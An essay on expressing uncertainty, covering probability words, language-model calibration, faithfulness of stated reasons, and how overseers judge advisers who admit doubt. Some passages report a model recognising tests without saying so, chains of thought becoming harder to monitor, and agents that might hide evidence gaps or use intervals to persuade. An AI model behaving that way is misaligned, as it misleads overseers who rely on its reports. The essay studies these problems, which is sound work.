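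Readers disagree more about what negative phrases mean than about positive ones. In Wintle's experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Negative phrases also draw attention to the event not happening, which can change a decision even when the reader has the right number in mind. In another experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given both phrases the same probability. If the payment agent writes that database overload is "unlikely", the manager may send the engineer home, but he may keep her if it writes that there is "some chance" of overload, even though both phrases could mean 25%.

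A reader's first language matters too. *Lost in translation* compares how the British and Chinese public understand the IPCC's phrases. Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the panel's meaning and varied more. Translation and culture could both contribute. Dhami and Mandel add that people reading in a second language distinguish less clearly between words for high and low probabilities. Numbers seem to help, since they made readings more alike across languages in the 24-country study.

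### The dispute over words and numbers

Defenders of probability words argue that most judgements in foreign affairs are too subjective for numbers. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had tried percentages in 1976, told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone using them to state likelihood. Experts who disagree can also accept the same word, which helps a committee finish its report but can hide the disagreement, as Kent found with "a serious possibility".

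If Lowenthal is right, rounding a forecast into a broad band should not make it less accurate. Suppose an event has probability *p*, an adviser states *q*, and the score is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is then *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the error added by stating *q* instead of *p*. Rounding a correct 60% to 67.5%, the midpoint of the American "likely", raises the average error from 0.240 to 0.246, or about 2%. Rounding a correct 6% to 12.5%, the midpoint of "very unlikely", raises it by about 7%.

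But rounding can also help if the original figures are inaccurate. A forecaster who says 94% about events that happen 80% of the time would do better with "very likely", whose midpoint is 87.5%. So the value of precise numbers depends on how good the forecasters are.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. Forecasters gave percentage chances for events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers then grouped the percentages into seven bands to match the official probability words, three to match low, moderate and high confidence, or two to match phrases like "we assess".

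Coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule, and a broad range of forecasters could make useful distinctions finer than the bands. This is good evidence against the view that the extra digits are arbitrary. However, most of the forecasters worked outside government, and every question had a checkable outcome. The result therefore applies much more directly to an agent's forecast that the service will fail again tonight than to the 60% it gives for the cause of last night's failure.

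*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numerical probabilities give readers an illusion of rigour, in experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information, the opposite of what an illusion of rigour should produce. The experiments used survey scenarios, so they show that numbers made readers more cautious but not that their decisions improved.

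The same experiments gave one good argument for using words. When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who estimated badly. False precision thus seems to be a greater danger for the writer than for the reader. It may be fairly easy to reduce, since Friedman (2025) reports in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of training significantly improved probability judgements in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

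Less numerate readers struggle with probability words too. Both Wintle and colleagues and Mandel and Irwin found that these readers' interpretations of the words agreed less with the official scales. The experiments therefore give little support to another common argument for using words, that they are easier for people who are bad with numbers.

Analysts' dislike of numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added tenths to its probability phrases from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts at first resisted using numbers, particularly percentages, which they thought would look like scientific measurements, but they later grew used to them. Tenths seem a sensible compromise for rough estimates, although they are too coarse for very small risks.

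### Which number to put in the sentence

The experiments mostly placed a word's official range beside it, which can cause a new misunderstanding. If the agent writes "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word, but the manager may think it describes this outage and that the agent can't be more precise, when its estimate is 60%. For this reason, Mandel and Irwin recommend replacing the word with a number or range for the event itself. Budescu, Broomell and Por would keep the word but adjust the range to the evidence. When the sentence included a narrow range, their readers thought "very likely" could cover values spanning 11 points on average, compared with 23 for the wide range.

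Ranges have other drawbacks. Dhami and Mandel report that some people take the top or bottom of a range as the most likely value. In one study, nearly half of the participants waited for more information when they saw a range, even though they also had a best estimate and waiting had a downside. A single figure avoids these problems, but it doesn't show how firm the estimate is, so the agent has to explain that separately.

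There is less evidence on whether adding a word to a number does harm. Mandel and Irwin found no difference in agreement between numbers alone and numbers with words. They also cite a study in which patients overestimated the side effects of a cancer treatment in both formats, but by far more when a word such as "common" accompanied the number. On balance, an adviser should rely on the number and gains little by adding a word.

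A scale in an appendix is not enough for any adviser, human or machine. Most of Wintle's readers never opened a table that was one click away, and a busy manager will probably look even less often than volunteers whose only task was to interpret the words. A number in the sentence is clearly better. Even so, in the four experiments, 18% to 60% of the estimates fell outside a range the reader had just seen. Some of these readers may have given their own view of the event instead of the writer's, and others may have misunderstood the range. An agent that writes "60%" removes the ambiguity from its own sentence, but it still can't assume that the manager will use 60% when he decides whether to keep the engineer on call.

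## Does what an AI says match what it knows?

A manager who reads "60%" correctly can still be misled if the figure doesn't reflect the evidence the agent had. The agent may state a confidence that differs from the one implied by how it handled the logs, choose a word that doesn't suit that confidence, or give reasons that didn't produce its answer. *Faithfulness* is agreement between what a system says about its confidence or reasons and what produced its answer.

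### From confidence to word

Language models interpret probability words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven expressions meant, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people in 20 older studies, and they agreed almost exactly with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People disagreed about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

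Most of the models' other figures were slightly too high. On average, the models put "likely" and "unlikely" about 5 points higher than people did (the two averages add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people), and "very likely" and "very unlikely" just over 1 point higher. When a model writes "unlikely", the word may therefore indicate a slightly higher probability than the reader assumes, and Petridis and colleagues warn that this could give false reassurance about a side effect or a fault. The evidence is thin for treating the shift as a problem with negative words, as their abstract does. The extra shift for negative words averaged only 2 points, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Even 5 points is small compared with the disagreement among the human readers Wintle and colleagues tested.

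An earlier comparison seems to contradict this. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared several models with a survey of 123 people and found that GPT-4 and people gave different probabilities for 12 of 17 phrases. The later journal version found differences for 13, according to *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon), a University of Southern California article. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% when a reader assumes it means about 65%.

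Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Tang and colleagues counted a phrase as divergent if a statistical test detected any difference, so GPT-3.5's "probable" counted even though its median was only 5 points from the human one. Petridis and colleagues looked at the size of the gaps and whether the phrases were in the right order. The two studies also agree in several places. GPT-4's median matched the human one for "almost certain" and "about even", and both studies found that models put "likely" too high. The 15-point gap for GPT-4's "likely" is large enough to affect decisions. Newer models may have narrowed it, but the studies are hard to compare because they used different human surveys, and Tang and colleagues put the phrases in short scenarios while Petridis and colleagues gave them alone.

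Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested 10 models on statements containing expressions of uncertainty. As Petridis and colleagues summarise the result, a model gave the same expression a higher probability when the model took the statement to be true, and this effect was much larger than in people. If the payment agent already favoured the settings change and read an engineer's note that a database fault was "unlikely", it might take her to mean 10% when she meant 30%.

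A report requires the opposite skill, turning a probability into a word. Petridis and colleagues tested both directions by giving a model a number, asking for a phrase, and then separately asking what number the phrase meant. If 60 became "likely" and "likely" became 70, the error was 10. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. GPT-5.5 had an error of 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 6.6. Smaller models did much worse. GPT-5.4 had an error of 5, its "mini" version 9 and its "nano" version 27. A company that uses a cheap small model to write up a larger model's findings could lose most of the information in the estimate. The test can't detect a model that uses words consistently but means something different by them than its readers do.

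Choosing a probability phrase from evidence is harder than choosing one from a number. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one. In one example, 12 of 20 heights were below 99, and the model had to choose among five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", to describe how likely the next height was to be below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance but was often inconsistent. It sometimes kept the same phrase when the question changed enough to need a different one.

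### From evidence to stated confidence

A model can interpret "very likely" correctly and still attach it to answers that are often wrong. In *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and attach phrases like this to their answers. They then calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" corresponded to 0.36, although people take it to mean about 0.85. "Almost certain" corresponded to 0.68, slightly below "I think" at 0.71.

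These fitted numbers are not simple accuracy rates, and they can be unstable for phrases that a model rarely uses. The number for "likely" was zero, which is hard to believe as a general meaning. But GPT-4o's average error in the round-trip test was only 7 points, so its main problem seems to be the confidence behind the words, which better definitions of the phrases would not fix. On school mathematics problems, Duan and colleagues found a discrimination of 0.41 when they gave GPT-4o's phrases their human meanings, which is worse than guessing. With the fitted meanings it rose to about 0.6, so a record of past answers helps a little.

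Asking a model for a number doesn't guarantee a better result. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' stated confidence was almost always near the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. Like the adviser who gave 60% every time, such a model doesn't help overseers tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is also overconfident. Those were older models, but a newer model's good results on other tasks would not show that it is calibrated.

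Researchers need a separate measure of a model's internal confidence to test whether its stated confidence is faithful. They often get one by repeated sampling, which means running the same prompt many times. A model generates its words partly at random, so the answers can differ, and researchers take the share that agree on an answer as the model's confidence in it. If the payment agent investigates the same logs 20 times and identifies the settings change as the cause 12 times, its sampled confidence in that cause is 60%.

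Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use this measure to define faithful hedging. For each claim, *C* is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict it, and *D* is how certain the claim sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of the claim is

1 − |*D* − *C*|

and a response with several claims gets their average. If the agent writes that the settings change caused the outage, without any hedge, *D* is 1 and the score is 0.6. If it writes "60%", the score is 1.

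To compare models, researchers sort responses into ten groups by sampled confidence and average the groups' scores. A model that sounds completely certain of everything gets about 0.5. Eikema and colleagues found that ordinary models scored barely above that, and that asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only slightly.

They then trained models to do better. For each of 5,654 factual questions, they sampled ten answers, measured how closely each answer agreed with the others, and rewrote it with a hedge that reflected that agreement. A model trained on the rewritten answers learned to hedge suitably when it answered only once. The method needs no answer key because it aims to make the model report its existing confidence, not to correct that confidence. The table shows the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions. Training used only questions from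 PopQA.

| Version of the model | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Prompt asking for uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained to hedge in words | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained to give a number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, less than four percentage points on each set. But Eikema and colleagues tested only fairly small open models on short factual questions, which are much easier to hedge than a report with a dozen connected claims.

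A high faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee a useful sentence. Eikema and colleagues' main list of hedges uses "impossible" for any confidence up to 10%. On PopQA, where the model usually didn't know the answer, about a third of its responses named somebody and called that answer impossible. In the payment case, a model using this list could call a 10% risk impossible, even though that is four times the manager's 2.5% threshold. A list with "highly improbable" at the bottom did just as well on faithfulness, so the wording is easy to change, and giving a number instead would avoid the problem.

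The usual score also has a technical flaw. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that it gives 0.5 to any confidence group with no responses. If a model's sampled confidence is always above 60%, only four of the ten groups have any responses, so even perfect faithfulness in those four gives (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10, or 0.7. The paper proposes averaging only over the range of confidence that the model shows. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same correction and scores each step of a model's reasoning separately. Scoring by step suits a causal report because the agent may have good evidence that payment requests failed and much weaker evidence that the settings change caused the failures.

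A more basic limit of repeated sampling is that it measures whether answers agree, not whether they are true. *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, from MIT EECS, notes that even an impressive model may be confidently wrong. If the database logs are missing and the remaining logs all point to the settings change, the agent may blame the change 20 times out of 20. Writing "100%" would then be faithful, but it would badly mislead the manager. Faithfulness helps the manager only to the extent that the agent's internal confidence is well founded.

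### From reasons to answer

When the manager asks why the agent blamed the settings change, the agent writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before, including the logs and its own answer. A capable model can use these to build a good argument for the settings change, whatever led it to that answer. The explanation may be accurate, but the model can write a convincing one without an accurate record of its own processing.

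Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on the written steps. But a model can also do part of the reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that written reasoning is becoming a weaker check as models improve, though neither shows that these models leave out their real reasons in any particular report.

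Asking a model for reasons can even change its answer. In a second version of their test, Petridis and colleagues asked models to explain each number in a few sentences. Most models' answers became more consistent, but the models disagreed more with one another. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes reversed the scale and once reasoned that "impossible" meant 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing. Its explanation showed what had gone wrong, which a reader could not have worked out from the number alone.

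An overseer can test an AI's stated reasons by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose the company runs the agent 100 times on the same outage logs, and it blames the settings change 60 times. The company then adds a note to the incident ticket in which a senior engineer says she suspects the change, and the agent blames it in 80 of 100 new runs. If chance doesn't explain the difference, the note changed the agent's answer in at least 20 or so of those 80 runs. If all 80 reports cite only the timing of the errors, then at least 20 or so of them leave out the note even though it changed the answer, and nobody can tell which ones.

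Karvonen and colleagues took the same approach when they graded explanations by the predictions that follow from them. The approach's weakness is that the tester has to guess what might have influenced the model. A company that thinks to plant an engineer's opinion will learn only about that opinion's influence.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research studies a model's internal workings directly, so it could in principle find influences that nobody thought to test. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called *activations*, which people can't read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn them into sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild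 the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases, the descriptions showed that the model had represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers checked these cases with other methods. This gap matters to overseers because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in actual use.

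However, the method partly recreates the problem it is meant to solve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training rewards descriptions for allowing the activation to be rebuilt, and does not explicitly reward them for being faithful. The descriptions are also fluent and plausible, so an overseer who distrusts the agent's own explanation has some reason to distrust these too. Even a correct description shows only that some information was present, not that it affected the answer. The activations might represent the engineer's suspicion even if the agent would have blamed the settings change anyway.

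Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey writes, after long aiming for a full account of how models work. One reason is the concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. He says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use such tools because it doesn't have access to the activations.

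### The weakest point in a causal report

Stated reasons are probably the least reliable part of a causal report. Vague wording is the easiest problem to fix, because the agent can write the number instead of a word like "likely". Stated confidence is harder, but the company can compare it with repeated samples and, for forecasts, with outcomes. Stated reasons have no comparably simple score. Planted notes test one suspected influence at a time, and results from tools that read activations still need confirmation from other methods.

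An argument can be sound even if it isn't what led the agent to its answer. If the agent writes that errors began four minutes after the settings change, an engineer can check this in the log without knowing how the agent reached its view. This is a good reason to prefer checkable evidence to an account of the agent's thinking.

But checking the facts in a report doesn't reveal what the agent left out. The manager also needs the evidence for database overload, and he won't get it by asking the agent why it blamed the settings change.

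## Do overseers punish an adviser who admits doubt?

An agent that blames the settings change but also reports the evidence for database overload admits that it could be wrong. Experiments suggest that people mostly do not penalize advisers for stating probabilities and ranges, but do penalize them for saying they are "not sure". The doctoral dissertation *(when) Do Consumers Prefer Uncertainty?* (2019) describes a widespread belief that people reward advisers who offer certainty, even about inherently uncertain events. If people always did so, honest advisers would lose their audience to bolder ones.

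### The confidence heuristic

People often take an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a rule of thumb that psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. The reasoning, as Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, is that people are confident when they know they are right, and their confidence makes them persuasive. The rule can work well for two colleagues who want the same outcome when only one of them has read the logs. It fails when confidence doesn't depend on knowledge, as with language models that state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

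*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reviews the experiments behind the heuristic. People were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. They also preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out how accurate the advisers had been.

Sah and colleagues (2013) describe experiments in which Tenney and colleagues gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony. When people learned that a witness had made an error, it badly damaged the witness's credibility if the witness had been confident, but did much less harm if the witness had been less confident. Sah and colleagues take this to suggest that calibration matters more than confidence.

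But a manager can only penalise errors he learns about, and he may never learn that the agent blamed the wrong cause. The agent would then keep the credibility it gained by sounding sure. The confidence heuristic is therefore likely to do the most harm when an agent explains why something happened. It can also affect AI training, where people often rate answers without knowing which are right.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

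An adviser can express uncertainty by admitting doubt ("I'm not sure") or by giving the probability of an event ("there is a 60% chance"). In a 2018 paper, Gaertig and Simmons tested whether people react differently to the two. In some of the studies, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people predicted the results of that day's sports games with advice based on betting markets. The advice was always good, but the researchers varied how confident the advisers sounded.

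People rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", as in earlier research. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one result was "more likely" than another. They did rate advice that a team would "probably" win below a flat prediction that it would win, although they were no less likely to follow uncertain advice in their own predictions. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

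The contrast between adviser and event doesn't explain all of this. "I am 60% confident" also describes the adviser, but people rated advice in that form the same as advice given with certainty. Precision seems to matter too, since a number shows that the adviser has thought about the uncertainty, while "not sure" and "probably" leave the reader to guess its size. People also preferred uncertain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher, so these results are less reassuring for an agent whose best explanation is only 40% likely.

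The 2023 paper measured whether people follow such advice when money depends on it. Its 12 studies recruited 17,615 participants online in the United States. Participants first made their own prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a *confidence interval*, a range with a stated chance of containing the true answer. In one study, everyone read that two football teams would score 45 points in total, and half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, people then chose whether their own guess or the adviser's would determine their bonus.

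In two studies, people could revise their prediction instead, and the researchers calculated how far they moved towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (adviser's prediction − initial prediction)

Someone who first predicts 50 points, then reads an adviser's prediction of 40 and changes their own to 45, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The table shows four of the studies.

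| Subject of the prediction | Participants | Measure | Best guess alone | With interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in football games | 3,842 | Chose the adviser's guess | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Hits in baseball games, with random advice | 1,233 | Chose the adviser's guess | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| US deaths from Covid-19 | 3,622 | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Answers to an earlier survey | 1,959 | Chose the adviser's guess | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) |

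Adding an interval made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The gain was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. None of the 12 studies found a significant loss overall, contrary to the common belief that admitting doubt makes people less likely to follow advice. In the survey study, people also rated the same guess as more accurate when it came with an interval.

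In that baseball study, the interval made people more likely to follow random advice, even though their own guesses were better. Another baseball study compared good advice with random advice and found no sign that the interval's effect depended on the quality of the advice. An interval can therefore make an adviser more persuasive without making them more reliable. An AI system that learned to persuade could attach intervals to everything, whether or not they were informative.

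Most of the gain came from people whose own guess fell outside the interval. In the survey study, these people switched to the adviser's guess 36% of the time without a 95% interval and 46% of the time with one. When people's own guesses fell inside it, the interval made no significant difference. In the Covid-19 study, people whose guesses fell inside the interval gave the advice less weight when they could see the range, 0.37 instead of 0.43. Some readers seem to take a range as a sign that their own view is unreasonable, and others as a sign that they can keep it. A manager who already blames the database might likewise take the agent's 25% as permission to keep blaming it.

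### Doubt about events that have already happened

Most of these studies asked about the future, where everyone expects some uncertainty. Over-precise experts seem more credible in some studies, and experts who give ranges do in others. Rude (2023) asks whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive could explain the difference. Alquist, in *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, suggests that people may most dislike not knowing facts that already exist, because they then see the problem as specific to themselves. If they judge advisers the same way, the manager may forgive the agent for not knowing whether the service will fail tonight but expect it to know why the service failed last night.

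The survey study is some evidence against this. The 100 people in the earlier survey had already answered, so the facts existed and the adviser didn't know them. The intervals still helped at least as much as in the sports studies. But the participants were estimating a number, and a range is a familiar way to express doubt about a number. No participant in the 12 studies had to choose between rival causes.

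### What officials and officers say

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI-based intelligence should reach decision-makers. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, and on a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise simulated an election security crisis and gave the officials results from a fictitious but technically plausible AI system.

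The officials examined these results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to corroborate the findings. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. In the payment case, such officials might accept the agent's report that errors began after the settings change, but want an engineer to confirm that the change caused them. That seems sensible, since the logs show only when the errors began.

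This is distrust of AI as a source, which is different from punishing an adviser for admitting doubt. To test for such punishment, the researchers would have had to give some officials a finding with a stated probability and others the same finding without one. The exercise does show that technical caveats can exclude people. Participants with technical expertise led the discussion and left others out of parts of it, and one official said they knew too little about AI to feel able to decide. An interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill or interpretation from the reader.

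Senior officers in Norway wanted analysts to be more explicit about uncertainty. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught (2019) interviewed ten officers who used military intelligence, mostly generals and admirals, and spoke to eight analysts. Most of the officers preferred likelihoods expressed in words. If time allowed, most also wanted several scenarios, each with its own likelihood and analytic confidence. Several complained that analysts supplied plenty of facts but seemed reluctant to make predictions, and one stressed the importance of "daring to be explicit about uncertainties". Another said that commanders planning an operation often need more than the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action.

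In interviews like these, people report what they think they want, or think they ought to want. An officer may sincerely ask for four scenarios and still act on whichever one the analyst presents best. The researchers also chose the officers for their experience and authority, so the officers' views may not be typical. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their exercise, in which participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

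The experiments measured what people did, but the participants were online volunteers playing for a few dollars. Evidence about professionals who use AI is still scarce. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, says it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that AI models generate, or how that information affects their trust in the models and reliance on them.

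### The case for a gist

*Fuzzy-trace theory*, a psychological theory of how people understand and use information, helps explain why a manager might want one clear account. It holds that people remember a report in two forms at once. The *verbatim* form preserves exact words and numbers, and the *gist* is what the report means in context, often as a simple contrast such as "some" and "none". People prefer to decide on the gist. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, applies the theory to intelligence and warns that a reader may take a bare 65% as low, moderate or high, depending on the base rate they have in mind. A manager who receives only percentages will therefore have to make up the gist himself.

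A well-known experiment illustrates the theory. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most choose the certain option. But most gamble when the same options are worded as deaths: either 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The numbers are equivalent, but the gists differ. Saving some people sounds better than perhaps saving none, while a chance that nobody dies sounds better than some people dying.

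Researchers have tested this explanation by leaving out parts of the gamble. If they omit the two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which readers can infer, the difference between the two versions shrinks. If they keep that part and omit the chance of saving everyone, the difference returns. This supports the theory because the odds stay the same and only the mention of "none" changes. Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. In one study that Broniatowski cites, intelligence agents showed larger biases on such problems than other adults.

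Broniatowski also applies the theory to a dispute over aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 invasion. The CIA concluded that they were "probably intended" for enriching uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought this use was credible but unlikely, and that the tubes were more likely for rockets. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency found the CIA's presentation very compelling, which Broniatowski attributes to its simpler gist. The example is weaker evidence than the experiments, because some of the Energy Department's assessments had limited distribution and many readers may never have seen them. The CIA also hedged its conclusion with "probably", so the example doesn't cleanly compare a clear claim with a hedged one.

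His practical advice is more persuasive. If several scenarios are possible, the adviser should say so in the gist itself and connect the figures to it. The payment agent could write: "The settings change is the most likely cause (60%), but the risk of database overload (25%) is high enough to keep an engineer on call tonight." The manager can remember and repeat that sentence, and it includes the doubt that affects his decision. The agent needs to know the stakes to write it, because 25% sounds small without the 2.5% threshold for comparison.

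Fuzzy-trace theory therefore supports giving the manager a clear main message, but not necessarily a single causal story. It also predicts that coherent stories will influence people whether or not they are accurate. An adviser who chooses the gist has considerable power over the decision, since they can describe the same 25% chance as "unlikely" or "a serious risk". This is a good reason to keep the figures beside the gist. Broniatowski leaves open how well the laboratory findings apply to intelligence work and which mix of gist and detail best preserves an adviser's credibility.

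### Which doubts cost credibility

An adviser can probably state a probability or a reasonable range without losing credibility, but should avoid a bare "I'm not sure" and has little reason to write "probably". However, readers interpret confidence differently. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* used a short test of whether people stop to question their first answer to a problem. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify it.

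The same research found that advisers who make several predictions seem more expert if their confidence varies from one to the next. They can even gain by lowering their average confidence if they vary it more. An agent that gives 90% for some failures and 30% for others should therefore seem more expert than one that always gives 60%. This rewards agents for telling likely failures from unlikely ones if the variation follows the evidence, but readers who see only the variation can't tell whether it does.

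Admitting doubt early may also protect an adviser later, because people who have heard about the uncertainty should be less shocked if things turn out badly. Reviews of the research find that the penalty for admitting uncertainty is smaller than supposed and sometimes absent. Still, Stedtnitz, writing about political communication, notes that leaders have reason to fear that people will ask why they should follow rules based on predictions that might be wrong.

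Much less is known about how overseers react when an adviser admits that the evidence itself is poor. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* separates this from uncertainty about an estimate, much as intelligence services separate analytic confidence from likelihood. It notes that most research has dealt with uncertainty that can be given as a number. If the agent writes that half the database logs are missing, the manager may well trust its 60% estimate less, and he would be right to. An agent that hid the gap to avoid this would leave him trusting the estimate more than he should.

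## How can a false story beat a true one on the same facts?

A false story can beat a true one by making the known facts look less surprising, especially if its author chose the story after seeing those facts. Detail can also make a story more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. The payment agent's chain has four links, from the shortened timeout to the stopped service. If each link has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain is only 41% likely. Many readers will still find it more convincing than the bare claim that the change caused the failure.

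### Why detail convinces

Two things together can never be more probable than either alone. People who judge otherwise commit the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

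Clearer wording helped only a little. When the plain option became a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated it as less probable. When students had to choose which description to bet on, 56% made the mistake. So did 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Practising physicians did no better in their own field, where an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

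Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, but 60 of the 62 physicians whom the researchers asked had not read the symptoms in that way. As the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, another test ruled out this misreading by showing each person only one version. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants, mostly professional analysts, gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group's average estimate for a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

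The invasion gave forecasters a cause, and causes seem especially persuasive as details. In one problem, 58% of students thought that a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. Motives work similarly. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings. 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict, but 50% did when the finding added that he killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police".

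Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive makes a story seem more probable when the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader at once. They warn that an attorney who guesses at a motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although the guesses can only make it less probable. An AI that has read the logs can supply many details that meet these conditions.

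### The stories jurors build

Jurors hear evidence out of order and with gaps. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) sets out the *story model*, in which jurors make sense of the evidence by arranging it into a causal story. They then learn from the judge what each verdict requires and choose the verdict that best matches their story. They prefer a story that is complete, consistent and plausible, and they feel surest when only one coherent story is available. The Open University's *Jury decision making: what's the story?* describes the model as the most popular psychological theory of jury decisions.

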